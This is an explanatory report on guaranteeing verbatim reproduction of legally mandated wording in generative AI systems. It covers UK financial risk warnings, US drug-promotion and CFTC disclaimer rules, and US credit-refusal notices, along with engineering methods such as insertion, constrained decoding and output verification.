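# Guaranteeing word-for-word reproduction of legally required text in generative AI systems

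## Mandated wording and the ways a generative system can deliver it

Some laws fix the exact words that a business must show its customers. In the United Kingdom, a firm that promotes shares in an unlisted company to ordinary investors must include a warning that begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest". The second sentence adds that the investment is high-risk and that "you are unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, sets this wording in a section of its rulebook, *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*.

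Suppose such a firm puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model with the warning in its instructions. A customer asks about a share offer in a small brewery. The reply is accurate and polite, and the warning follows, but the model has changed one clause to "you may not be protected if something goes wrong". An editor might well let that pass, but it presents a likely lack of protection as merely possible, and the firm had no discretion to change the wording.

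Mandated text is wording that a law or regulator requires a business to show or say. The deployer is the business that puts a generative system in front of users and answers for its output. Businesses have long delivered mandated text by storing it in a letter template or web page and reproducing it unchanged. A generative system composes each reply anew, so it may alter the wording.

### How a language model produces text

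A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In English, tokens mostly match words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German title of twelve words that comes to 27 tokens. In the book's running English example, the text is "so long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

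The probabilities start as raw scores. The network computes a score u for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens j

τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities above. Another chapter of the textbook, *Large Language Models*, sets out this calculation. Halving the temperature to 0.5 widens the differences, raising "all" to 0.59 and lowering "that" to 0.02.

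The system then chooses a token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "your" about one time in seven. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Developers mostly use sampling because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text.

When a model generates mandated text by sampling, the chance of reproducing it exactly is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each given the ones before it. If every correct token in a 35-token warning has a probability of 0.999, the whole warning comes out right with probability 0.999³⁵, or about 0.966, so roughly one reply in 29 contains an error. For a 500-token notice, the chance of an exact copy is 0.61. In practice, the probabilities vary more from token to token. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model copies, most correct tokens lead the alternatives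 by a wide margin, and errors cluster where the margin is small.

On shared servers, greedy decoding often produces different strings from the same model and input, even though it should produce the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the way servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen. Engineers can remove the effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, that produces repeatable output with a performance overhead of about 34%.

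A deployer who rents a model from a vendor has less control. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random draw, but promises only a best effort to repeat a response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, as well as top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the more likely tokens. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings.

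Even perfect repeatability would not fix the brewery chatbot's problem. If "may" is the most likely word after "and you", greedy decoding produces the softened clause for every customer who asks.

### Text in the prompt and text from training

The words of the warning can reach the output from the prompt or from the weights. The prompt is everything the software gives the model for this reply: the deployer's standing instructions, the customer's question and any documents the software has looked up. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusted while the model practised predicting enormous amounts of text. A prompt doesn't change the weights, only the context from which the model predicts.

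A model generates the warning token by token instead of reading it from a stored file. It reproduces a passage from its training data word for word when training has made each token overwhelmingly likely given the ones before it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter novel from a short snippet of its opening. Most texts have not circulated as widely. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models by giving them the first 40% of the words of various riddles and asking for the rest. All nine completed one widely circulated riddle, but none could complete certain others. A deployer has no reason to assume that a model can reproduce a given regulatory notice as reliably as a famous riddle.

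Wide circulation of a warning may not help a model reproduce the correct version. A law firm's briefing, *Promotion of High Risk Investments* (2023), prints the standard UK warning with "all your money invested" where the rule now has "all the money you invest", and the second half also differs. A model trained on both versions could produce either one or a blend.

The deployer controls the text in the prompt, and its presence there makes the model much more likely to produce the same tokens. But the model still has to predict them one by one, and both Zhang and colleagues and Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*) measured errors in text that models copied from their prompts. According to *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), training models to answer people also rewards helpful and concise replies, which may bias a model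 towards summarising or restructuring text it should repeat.

The two routes need separate tests. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark in German public law, has one task in which a model must recite a named provision from memory and another in which it writes a legal essay, in some runs with retrieved passages of law provided. Doing well on the essay task is weak evidence that a model can recite provisions from memory.

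### Four kinds of rule

How much harm a changed word does depends on the rule behind the text. Legal requirements on wording come in four kinds:

- An exact-wording rule sets out the words themselves and allows no others. The warning in the brewery case falls under one.
- A substantially-similar rule gives model wording and accepts close variants. The UK's longer risk summary, which opens from a link in the warning, comes near this kind: a firm may amend the FCA's text if it has a valid reason for each change and keeps a record of it.
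- A content rule states what the business must convey and leaves the words to the business, as when a firm that quotes a rate on a peer-to-peer loan must fairly describe the return an investor can expect after fees, defaults and tax.
- A presentation rule governs where, when, how large, how long or how clearly the text appears. On a website, the UK warning has to stay at the top of the screen while the customer scrolls.

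A text can fall under two kinds of rule at once. The brewery warning, for example, has fixed wording and a fixed place on the screen. Texts that appear close together can also fall under different kinds of rule. The risk summary is one click away from the warning, but a firm may adapt only the summary. A deployer who assumes that both may be adapted will build a system whose design breaks the rule. Under a content rule, a model's tendency to rephrase is an advantage, since it can fit the explanation of an expected return to the customer's question.

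### What "verbatim" means

Under an exact-wording rule, the output must reproduce the approved text verbatim, with every character in order and nothing changed or inserted within it. The approved text, called the master text, is stored with its version and the dates on which it is in force. Some master texts contain a blank. For example, before making certain offers, a UK firm must give a warning that opens with the customer's name. The output is then compared with the master text as completed with that name. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar standard in their copying tests of models, which count a single wrong character as a failure.

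Researchers often use a looser measure that can miss the errors that matter here. ROUGE-L, which *GPBam* uses to grade recitation, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The full UK warning for unlisted shares has 28 words, the brewery chatbot's version has 27, and the two share 25. The score is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Here that is 50/55, or 0.91 out of 1, so the softened warning would pass a threshold of 0.9.

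Other departures are tiny. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares the probability that a model reproduces a memorised passage exactly with the probability that its output is within a few edits of the passage. For one passage of the book *Orlando*, Llama 2 70B had a probability of 0.0007 of producing the exact text and 0.41 of producing text within five edits of it, and the differences were in punctuation. In a legal notice, a comma can change which words a condition governs, so a deployer cannot ignore all punctuation differences. It makes sense to list the acceptable differences beforehand, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one or a line break added by the screen, and to treat every other difference as an error.

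### Four separate requirements

A deployer has to ensure that the system chooses the right text, shows it whenever it is required, reproduces it character for character and presents it properly. A method that meets one of these requirements can still fail the other three.

Choosing the right text can be difficult because regulators issue many similar ones. The FCA's warning for cryptoassets has "you should not expect to be protected", while the one for unlisted shares has "you are unlikely to be protected". The warning for peer-to-peer loans has "prepared to lose money" in its opening, without the word "all". Some firms must omit the clause about protection. Code that pastes the share warning into a reply about a peer-to-peer loan fails to deliver the required text, even if it copies the warning exactly.

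A mandated text's trigger is the condition that makes it due in a given reply. For the UK warning, the trigger is a financial promotion, roughly an invitation or inducement to invest, that relates to one of the products covered. With a printed advertisement, someone at the firm decides once whether the warning is due. In a chat, that decision has to be made again at every turn. A customer might ask how brewery shares are taxed, and the answer might go on to praise the firm's current offer. If the software checked only the question when deciding whether a warning was due, it omits the warning, even though the correct wording is stored.

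In the opening case, the system chose the right warning and showed it at the right moment but softened a clause, so it failed only the third requirement.

A required warning can be the correct one, reproduced exactly, and still be hard to see because it appears in small grey type at the foot of a chat bubble. The FCA bans any design feature that makes a warning less visible, and lists small type, faded text and a position at the bottom of the promotion among those that might. Chat adds another difficulty, because messages scroll out of sight as the conversation goes on, while the UK warning has to stay on the screen. A program that compared the characters of the reply with the master text would detect neither problem.

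### The methods

Engineers have five main ways to get mandated text into a reply or to catch it when it goes wrong:

- Asking the model, as the brewery firm did, means putting the text in the prompt with an instruction to repeat it and leaving the rest to prediction.
- In insertion, ordinary code places the master text in the output, and the model never writes it.
- Constrained decoding works inside the generation loop and blocks, at each step, every token that would break a formal rule on the output.
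- Copying draws the words from a source in the input, either through a copy mechanism, a model component that gives probability to words already present there, or by reference, where the model names a passage by identifier or position and code fetches its words.
- Verification compares the finished output with the master text before it reaches the user, and a system fails closed if it withholds or replaces the output when that check does not pass.

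A deployer can combine these methods within the vendor's limits. For example, Anthropic offers most Claude Fable 5.2 customers structured outputs, which restrict a reply to a data format the developer defines. But the model does not accept prefilled replies, an older technique in which the developer writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues it.

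## What US drug-promotion rules fix word for word

The regulator wrote every word of the brewery's warning, but in US prescription drug promotion, Congress set the wording of only one short statement. For almost everything else that a company must tell people about a drug's risks, the rules specify only the content. A drug maker with an assistant on its brand website must therefore reproduce 19 words exactly and express far more risk information correctly in its own words.

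The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees this promotion and divides it into two classes, advertisements and promotional labeling. Advertisements appear in newspapers, magazines and journals, or on radio, television and telephone systems. Promotional labeling includes brochures, letters, films and other material that a company hands out. The required text depends on the class. According to FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads*, an advertisement that makes claims for a drug must give the drug's most significant risks. Promotional labeling that mentions a benefit must also include the prescribing information, the FDA-approved technical document for doctors.

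Section 202.1 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 202* reproduces, distinguishes drug advertising from labeling. Its examples of labeling include lantern slides and film strips, but websites and chat are not among the examples for either class. A company's lawyers therefore have to classify an AI assistant as advertising or labeling before its engineers can list the texts the assistant must deliver.

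### The reporting statement

Section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Misbranded Drugs and Devices*, sets the exact wording of a statement that published advertisements aimed at consumers must carry in "conspicuous text". The statement's first sentence encourages people to report negative side effects of prescription drugs to the FDA. The second gives a toll-free number and the web address of MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme.

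The FDA's page has a slightly different version, with "Visit MedWatch or call" where the statute has the full web address followed by a comma. If the address and the phone number count as one word each, the two versions share 18 of their 19 words and score 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The statute's wording is binding, because the FDA can't amend an act of Congress on a web page, and the FDA offers the page only to explain basic concepts to the public. The FDA may have dropped the address because the name MedWatch can carry a link on a screen, but readers of a printed copy would have no address to visit. A company that copied its master text from the FDA's page would store the wrong words, even though the regulator's website looks like the safest source.

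Even with the statute's version, a company has to decide which character differences to accept. PolicyRisk's unofficial copy has a long dash after the first digit of the phone number and hyphens in the rest, while the FDA's page has hyphens throughout. A dash of the wrong length misleads nobody, so it belongs on the company's list of acceptable differences.

The law is less clear about when the statement is required than about its wording. Section 502(n) does not apply to printed matter that the FDA classes as labeling, and "published" fits a magazine page better than a private chat reply. The FDA's page mentions the statement only for print advertisements. A cautious company could have code add the 19-word statement to every promotional reply, so it would not have to settle whether the statement is required.

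### Names and ingredients

Some shorter strings must also match an official source. When an advertisement features a brand name, the drug's established (generic) name must appear directly beside it, in letters at least half as large. The ingredients must appear in the same order as on the label, with the same quantities and with nothing between them except their own brand names. A model could therefore name every ingredient correctly and still break this rule by sorting them alphabetically or inserting explanations between them.

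Section 202.1 suggests linking the brand name to the established name with a phrase such as "brand of", with brackets, or by other suitable means. This is the closest the regulation comes to a rule allowing substantially similar wording.

### What an advertisement must convey about risk

Apart from a few exempt kinds, every prescription-drug advertisement must present "a true statement of information in brief summary" about side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) and effectiveness. Section 202.1 doesn't prescribe the wording of this statement, but it ties the content closely to the approved labeling. The company can't suggest a use that isn't in the labeling. It must disclose each specific side effect and contraindication in the labeling, though it may omit those unrelated to the advertised use if the labeling already allows that. The "brief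 summary" in a print advertisement can be long because it generally includes every risk.

A company also may not replace several side effects with one general term unless the approved labeling permits it. The regulation's example is "blood dyscrasias", which covers disorders such as leukopenia, agranulocytosis and neutropenia. A model trained to give concise answers can easily make this substitution. A check has to look for each named risk, because a reply can closely resemble the label and still omit one.

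Under the fair balance requirement, the amount of risk information needed depends on the rest of the text. A company that describes a drug's effectiveness in more depth than the law requires must balance that description with a summary of the risks, and a summary of comparable depth and detail meets the requirement. If the assistant adds the same 60-word risk paragraph to every reply, that paragraph may be enough after one sentence on what the drug treats but far too little after five paragraphs of trial results. An accurate risk paragraph also doesn't make up for a misleading claim elsewhere, because the duty to give a true statement applies to the entire advertisement.

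### Why copying the label can break the rule

Television and radio advertisements must include a major statement, which covers the drug's main side effects and contraindications. In 2007 Congress required companies to present it in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) set five standards for doing so, and companies had to comply by 20 November 2024. Four of them govern sound, on-screen text and distractions. The other requires "consumer-friendly language and terminology that is readily understandable".

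The FDA reasons that although a doctor has to prescribe the drug, the patient decides whether to ask about it, fill the prescription and keep taking it. Patients also know their own allergies and other medicines, and they can act on a warning only if they understand it. Companies have ample business reasons to describe benefits clearly, but in the FDA's view those reasons do not ensure that they describe risks clearly too.

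The prescribing information is written for doctors, so an advertisement that copies it accurately, word for word, could still break the language standard. Many viewers would not know, for example, that "neutropenia" means a shortage of white blood cells that fight infection. "Blood problems" is easier to understand, but it merges several specific conditions, which the ban on general terms is meant to prevent. The safe course is to describe each specific risk in plain language.

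This language standard binds only television and radio advertisements. For print, the FDA gives similar but nonbinding advice. Pink Sheet's *DTC Print Ads* reports on a revised draft guidance in which the agency advised companies to stop using package-insert text in the brief summary for consumers because it was too technical. The FDA suggested a Drug Facts box or a question-and-answer format instead. FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information*, the agency's list of promotion rules and guidances, dates the guidance to 2015 and still lists it as a draft. An assistant that explains risks in plain language is following this advice, but a separate check has to confirm that it hasn't left out any risks.

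### Boxed warnings and "Important Safety Information"

A boxed warning highlights a drug's serious risks in its prescribing information. The FDA approves the warning's wording as part of that document. Section 202.1 requires an advertisement to convey the risks that the box describes, but not to repeat the box verbatim.

Reminder advertisements, which name a drug without indicating its use, normally need no risk information. Companies can't run them for a drug with a boxed warning, except for some that give only prices. An assistant's greeting that names such a drug and mentions no risks could break this rule. Where promotional labeling must include the prescribing information, which contains the exact words of the boxed warning, code can attach the document unchanged.

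Drug websites commonly carry a block of risk text headed "Important Safety Information", a phrase that appears nowhere in section 202.1. The law requires companies to disclose the risks, but using that heading and repeating an identical block are company practice.

The FDA judges such a block by its substance. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(In)Box Full of Letters* describes an untitled letter, the milder of the FDA's two main kinds of enforcement letter, about promotional emails to health professionals. The FDA found that the safety information left out certain risks and did not list the others in order of severity. It listed adverse reactions before a risk from the precautions section, which made that risk seem less serious. If a company's block has such a fault, an AI system that reproduces it word for word will repeat the violation in every reply.

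A single approved block is still practical because the company's lawyers can review it once. But only the company's own policy requires the exact wording, so the company can rewrite the block without waiting for a regulator.

### Filing text that did not exist a moment ago

Drug companies rarely need the FDA's approval before they publish advertisements. Section 502(n) bars the agency from requiring it except in extraordinary circumstances. Under Section 202.1, one such case is when the FDA has told a company to include newly discovered dangers in its advertisements and the company fails to present an adequate plan for publicising them. Xtalks' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Promotional Labeling and Advertising for Biologics and Biosimilars* explains that companies may voluntarily submit drafts for advisory review. Once they publish, they must file Form FDA 2253 with specimen copies of the material.

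A single social-media post can require a filing. In 2025 the FDA sent Sprout Pharmaceuticals a warning letter over a post in which its chief executive promoted the drug Addyi without any risk information. The law firm Covington reports that the FDA also faulted Sprout for not submitting the post and the form when the post first appeared. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes the same charge against BioCorRx over a webpage that also hid side-effect information behind a click.

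The form was not designed for an assistant that composes its replies. Each newly worded promotional reply is arguably a new piece, first disseminated when the user sees it. On that reading, an assistant that holds 5,000 promotional conversations a day would need at least 5,000 filings a day.

The FDA has not settled the point. Its draft guidance on submitting interactive promotional media dates from 2014, before today's chatbots, and the agency has never finalised it. The draft is fairly clear about responsibility. According to Avalere Health's summary, a firm is responsible for promotion on sites that it owns, controls, creates, influences or operates, and for content that an employee or agent generates on its behalf.

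A company can keep filing manageable by limiting promotional claims to passages it has already filed. The model then chooses among, say, 300 approved answers, code inserts the chosen one, and the company files those 300 answers as specimens. The company could instead file the assistant's instructions with a sample of its replies, but no FDA document establishes that this would be enough. Letting the model write its own promotional claims is therefore hard to defend, even where a rule governs content rather than exact wording.

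### The FDA on chatbots and AI-written promotion

The FDA has no guidance specific to AI in drug promotion. Jason Cober, who worked at the agency for 17 years, eight of them as lead project manager in its drug-promotion office, said in a talk that no FDA guideline explains how to use AI in this work. *Experts offer tips for using AI*, from the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports the talk. The agency's list of promotion guidances, as of June 2026, includes none on AI either.

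The FDA appears not to have published any letter about a chatbot that promotes a prescription drug, although it has sent so many letters that one may have been overlooked. In 2025 it wrote to Exer Labs and SeniorLife Technologies, which sell AI health software, but those letters were about the medical uses the companies claimed for their products, not text written by a model.

The lack of specific guidance does not exempt companies. Section 502(n) covers advertisements that a manufacturer has "issued or caused to be issued", with no exception for text that software wrote. A company that puts an assistant on its website would struggle to argue that it did not cause the assistant's replies to be issued.

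The FDA uses AI to police drug promotion. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* says the agency committed to this. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), officials acknowledged at a conference that they use AI in connection with warning and untitled letters about promotional material. Skadden advises companies to check such letters for errors that no human reviewed, and to anticipate what the FDA's tools may find in advertisements filed on Form 2253. Those tools could find a missing risk even if a company files thousands of machine-written replies.

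### Enforcement since September 2025

On 9 September 2025 a presidential memorandum called for more transparency in drug advertising to consumers, and the FDA announced a crackdown involving thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. According to Covington, the FDA's drug-promotion office posted two letters in each of the first two quarters of 2025. In the third quarter, the agency's drug centre issued more than 50 warning letters and more than 50 untitled letters.

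*Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest broad total, 296 letters about promotional material between 9 September 2025 and 30 September 2026. The count comes from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies. Of the 212 that were warning letters, 98% were aimed at digital platforms, including 201 at branded websites. Only 52 of the 296 letters named a television advertisement. The trade group has an interest in showing that television is not the main offender, but the website figure is still relevant because a drug company's assistant would probably be on a branded website.

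Narrower counts are much lower. eMarketer's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026) reports 74 letters to drug and biologic manufacturers in 2025, 61 of them issued on 9 September. GRIP's *FDA maintains aggressive pace on drug‑ad enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports 18 for the first half of 2026, still more than in the last three years of the Biden administration. Letters to sellers of compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix and the FDA does not approve, probably account for much of the gap. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* mentions action against more than two dozen telehealth firms over compounded weight-loss drugs.

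Most of the grounds concern content. Covington's list for the autumn letters includes omitted risks, distracting visuals during the major statement and overstated effectiveness, but not a misworded reporting statement. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* reported in early December 2026 that the athlete Simone Biles, a spokesperson for Arcutis, had discussed the benefits of its drug Zoryve on television without mentioning the risks. An AI assistant that answered a question about a drug's benefits without mentioning its risks would make the same mistake.

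### The proposal to end adequate provision

Under section 202.1, a broadcast advertisement must contain a brief summary of all necessary risk information "unless adequate provision is made" for people to obtain the approved labeling. Companies can therefore speak the major statement and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. The FDA has suggested referring them to a healthcare provider, a toll-free number, a current magazine advertisement and a website.

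The government wants to close this route. HHS's fact sheet *Ensuring Patient Safety Through Reform of Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertisement Policies* calls it a loophole that the FDA created in 1997, which lets companies advertise without fully disclosing side effects. But Skadden (2025) points out that the regulation already contained the exception, and that the 1997 draft guidance told companies how to meet it. The guidance still had a large practical effect. The consumer group Public Citizen notes that broadcast advertisements had been extremely rare before then because a full summary took up so much airtime.

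A proposed rule appeared on the federal agenda of planned regulations in July 2026. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) gave December 2026 as its apparent publication date, though RAPS's *Experts* (2026) cautions that the FDA does not always keep to such timetables. On 11 November the rule was "still in the early stages", according to Zywicki's *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026). Publication would only open the proposal to public comment, so adequate provision remains the law for now.

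Companies would have to put the full brief summary into the broadcast itself. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) describes this as commercially unworkable in most cases. Zywicki regards the plan as a disguised ban that would harm free speech and leave patients less informed, and quotes the FDA's own forecast of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". Zywicki also thinks any advertisements that did run would contain too much medical jargon to help anyone. The FDA's earlier advice against package-insert text partly supports this, although the agency could require the longer summary to be in plain language too.

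Some supporters of tighter control think the proposal is too weak. In July 2026, Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban prescription-drug advertising to consumers. *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, an article in the group's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, argues that neither updated rules nor stronger enforcement can reduce the harm enough.

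Part of the dispute comes from confusing two requirements, which Levy distinguishes in RAPS's *FDA cracks down on drug ads, promises to end adequate provision ‘loophole’*. The major statement supplies fair balance within the advertisement, so viewers already hear the main risks. Adequate provision gives them access to the rest of the risk information. Supporters of the change can reply that a reference to a website informs only the people who follow it.

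The proposal targets broadcasts, so it would not directly change the rules for text replies on a website. It could affect assistants that speak on the telephone, because section 202.1 names telephone communications systems alongside radio and television. If the FDA treated a promotional call as a broadcast advertisement, the assistant would have to read the whole brief summary aloud.

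## What financial disclosure law fixes word for word

US drug law fixes one 19-word statement and leaves nearly all other wording to the company. Financial regulators fix much more text, some of it several hundred words long, but some of their rules set no wording. A London investment platform that sells both start-up shares and index funds, for example, must use the regulator's wording about the shares but write its own about the funds.

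### The US statement on hypothetical trading results

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. It oversees commodity trading advisors, which advise clients on futures trading, and commodity pool operators, which run funds that trade futures. Both may want to advertise how a strategy would have performed in the past. Such results tend to make the strategy look better than it is, because its designer already knew how prices had moved. Section 4.41(b) of title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore bars anyone from presenting these businesses' simulated or hypothetical results without a statement in prescribed wording.

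The CFTC's statement has 104 words in five sentences. It states that the results don't represent actual trading, that they may overstate or understate the effect of market factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that such strategies have the benefit of hindsight. It ends by disclaiming any promise of similar profits or losses. The CFTC swapped the order of two adjectives in 2007, and eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still carried that wording in June 2026.

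The official text appears to contain two mistakes. "Under-or over-compensated" lacks a space after the first hyphen, and "similar to these being shown" uses "these" where most writers would put "those". Both also appear in the CFTC notice that adopted the wording, *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007), so the website did not introduce them. A language model may well correct them. A deployer can reasonably accept the added space, but changing "these" to "those" replaces a word, which an exact-wording rule does not allow even when the change is an improvement.

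A firm can instead use a statement prescribed by a registered futures association. In 2007 the only such association was the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, and its statement was longer than the CFTC's. When a commenter questioned the need for two texts, the CFTC replied that the choice was useful to firms and that it knew of no problems in more than ten years. Generative systems could create problems, because a model exposed to both texts may start with one and finish with the other, producing a mixture that satisfies neither option.

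NFA (2019) also prescribes a separate disclaimer for composite results, which show what a portfolio could have achieved if its owner had divided the money among particular advisers. The firm must use this disclaimer in place of the standard NFA one.

The duty applies even to advertisements aimed only at professional and wealthy investors. Two commenters asked the CFTC to exempt these advertisements, but the agency refused because such investors can't necessarily tell when unexplained results are hypothetical. The NFA had largely exempted this material from its own rule, but Mayer Brown (2019) describes restrictions that the NFA introduced from January 2020.

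A chat reply can require the statement even if no one at the firm planned to advertise. If a client asks a trading adviser's AI assistant how the current strategy would have done in 2020, and the model calculates the return and answers "up 18%", that figure is a hypothetical result. Section 4.41 covers advice and literature sent over the internet, so it is safest to assume that the reply needs all 104 words of the statement.

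In written material, the statement must be prominent and "in immediate proximity" to the results. The CFTC declined to define a distance, but someone looking at the results must clearly see that the statement refers to them. A statement on the cover page does not meet this test. If the results span several pages, the statement must appear on enough of them to leave no doubt that it applies to the results. A disclaimer in a chatbot's welcome message resembles one on a cover page, so code should attach the statement to the message that contains the figures.

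This placement duty does not apply to oral presentations, but they must still include the statement. An adviser who quotes simulated results by telephone, for example, must give the statement, although the rule sets no time limit for doing so.

A trading adviser's disclosure document for prospective clients also contains fixed text that varies with the adviser's business. An adviser that may trade swaps must add three paragraphs about them. An adviser that is not also registered as a futures merchant or a retail foreign exchange dealer must add a final paragraph on where clients must place their money. A nine-word warning must come before any record of past performance. Most of these choices depend on facts about the firm, so its lawyers can settle them before any customer asks a question.

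### The UK warnings for high-risk investments

The warning for unlisted shares is one of four that the FCA prescribes in COBS 4.12A, which it last updated in October 2025. The others cover peer-to-peer loans, cryptoassets and long-term asset funds, whose holdings can take a long time to sell. Each warning has a short form for advertisements on platforms with character limits. For unlisted shares, the full warning is 162 characters long and the short form is 69.

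| Investment | Protection wording in the full warning | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted shares and similar securities | "and you are unlikely to be protected" | First sentence of the full warning |
| Peer-to-peer loans | "and are unlikely to be protected" | First sentence of the full warning |
| Cryptoassets and certain exchange-traded notes | "and you should not expect to be protected" | Same as for unlisted shares |
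| Long-term asset funds | "You do not have protection against poor performance" | A sentence that is not in the full warning |

Code that shortens a warning by cutting it at the first full stop would produce the right text for the first three rows but the wrong text for the fourth, so the short forms need their own master texts.

A firm may use the shorter warnings only when the full warning exceeds a limit set by a third-party marketing provider. If the firm designs a small chat window for its own website, no third party has set a limit, so the assistant has to show the full warning.

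The rule on leaving out the protection clause is hard to automate. When a firm covered by the UK's compensation scheme issues or provides the investment, and the firm's activity could give rise to a valid claim, the FCA requires the promoter to omit "and you are unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong" from the warnings for unlisted shares, peer-to-peer loans and cryptoassets. Only the unlisted-shares warning contains exactly those words, so a find-and-delete command would leave the other two unchanged. Customers would then read that they are unlikely to be protected when they might be.

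The firm's lawyers must therefore decide how to word the other two warnings without the clause. The FCA suggests taking outside legal advice on whether to omit it and requires the firm to record its reasons. A firm that sells every type of product covered needs ten master texts: four full warnings, three shortened versions and three short forms.

On a website or in an app, the warning also includes a link with the fixed words "Take 2 mins to learn more", which opens the risk summary in a pop-up box. The firm can drop those words if a third party's character limit leaves no room for them. If the firm expects customers who don't understand English well, it should add the warning in a suitable language. The FCA supplies only the English wording, so the firm has to approve a translation and store that too.

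Stricter rules apply to a direct offer, roughly a promotion that gives the customer a way to invest. After a customer asks for one, the firm generally has to wait at least 24 hours before sending it, so a chatbot can't answer a first request with an application form. Before the offer, the firm must also show the personalised warning that begins with the customer's name. Both requirements apply only to the first direct offer a customer receives from the firm. The current conversation may not show whether an offer is the first, so the system has to check customer records.

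A firm that pasted in the risk summaries behind the link exactly as published would break the instructions that come with them. FCA's *COBS 4 Annex 1 Risk summaries* contains alternative sentences in square brackets, and the firm must choose between them, mainly according to whether the business offering the investment is authorised. One alternative tells customers that the Financial Ombudsman Service can't consider complaints about the firm, while the other says it may be able to. A system could copy the wrong one word for word and misinform the customer about a legal right. The firm also has to remove the brackets and, on a screen, turn the printed web addresses into links.

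For long-term asset funds, a summary copied unchanged may be false. The published text describes a fund that accepts requests to sell once a month and makes investors wait 90 days, so the firm must adapt that passage to its own fund's terms. In any amended summary, new text must be in plain English, and the whole summary must still take no more than about two minutes to read.

### The notice that comes with a loan refusal

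The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include a notice about the Act, with the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

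The notice about the Act must be substantially similar to the prescribed wording. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives examples of acceptable changes. A lender may add that the Act allows certain credit-scoring systems to consider age, or mention a similar state law and the state agency that enforces it. Both examples add to the notice without shortening or rephrasing it.

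The ten sample forms in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* do not all word the notice the same way. In Form C-1, the protection against age discrimination depends on the applicant's capacity to make a binding contract. Form C-3 replaces this condition with "with certain limited exceptions". Form C-4 addresses the applicant directly and omits "in good faith" from C-1's protection for people who have exercised their consumer-credit rights. All three versions list the same protected grounds and name the agency.

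These variations show why a similarity score is a poor test of "substantially similar". The sentence listing the protected grounds has 69 words in both Form C-1 and Form C-4, and the two versions share 53 words in the same order, for a ROUGE-L score of 0.77. If a model copied the C-1 sentence but left out "marital status", its version would score 0.99. The score would therefore rank a notice that omits a legal protection well above the bureau's own rewording. A better check would first confirm that every ground is present.

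A lender doesn't need that check if it chooses not to reword the text. Code can insert the same approved version every time, and a rejected applicant gains little from a newly written paragraph about the Act.

A content rule governs the reasons for refusal, which must be the real ones. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references", the closest item on the standard list. The letter doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

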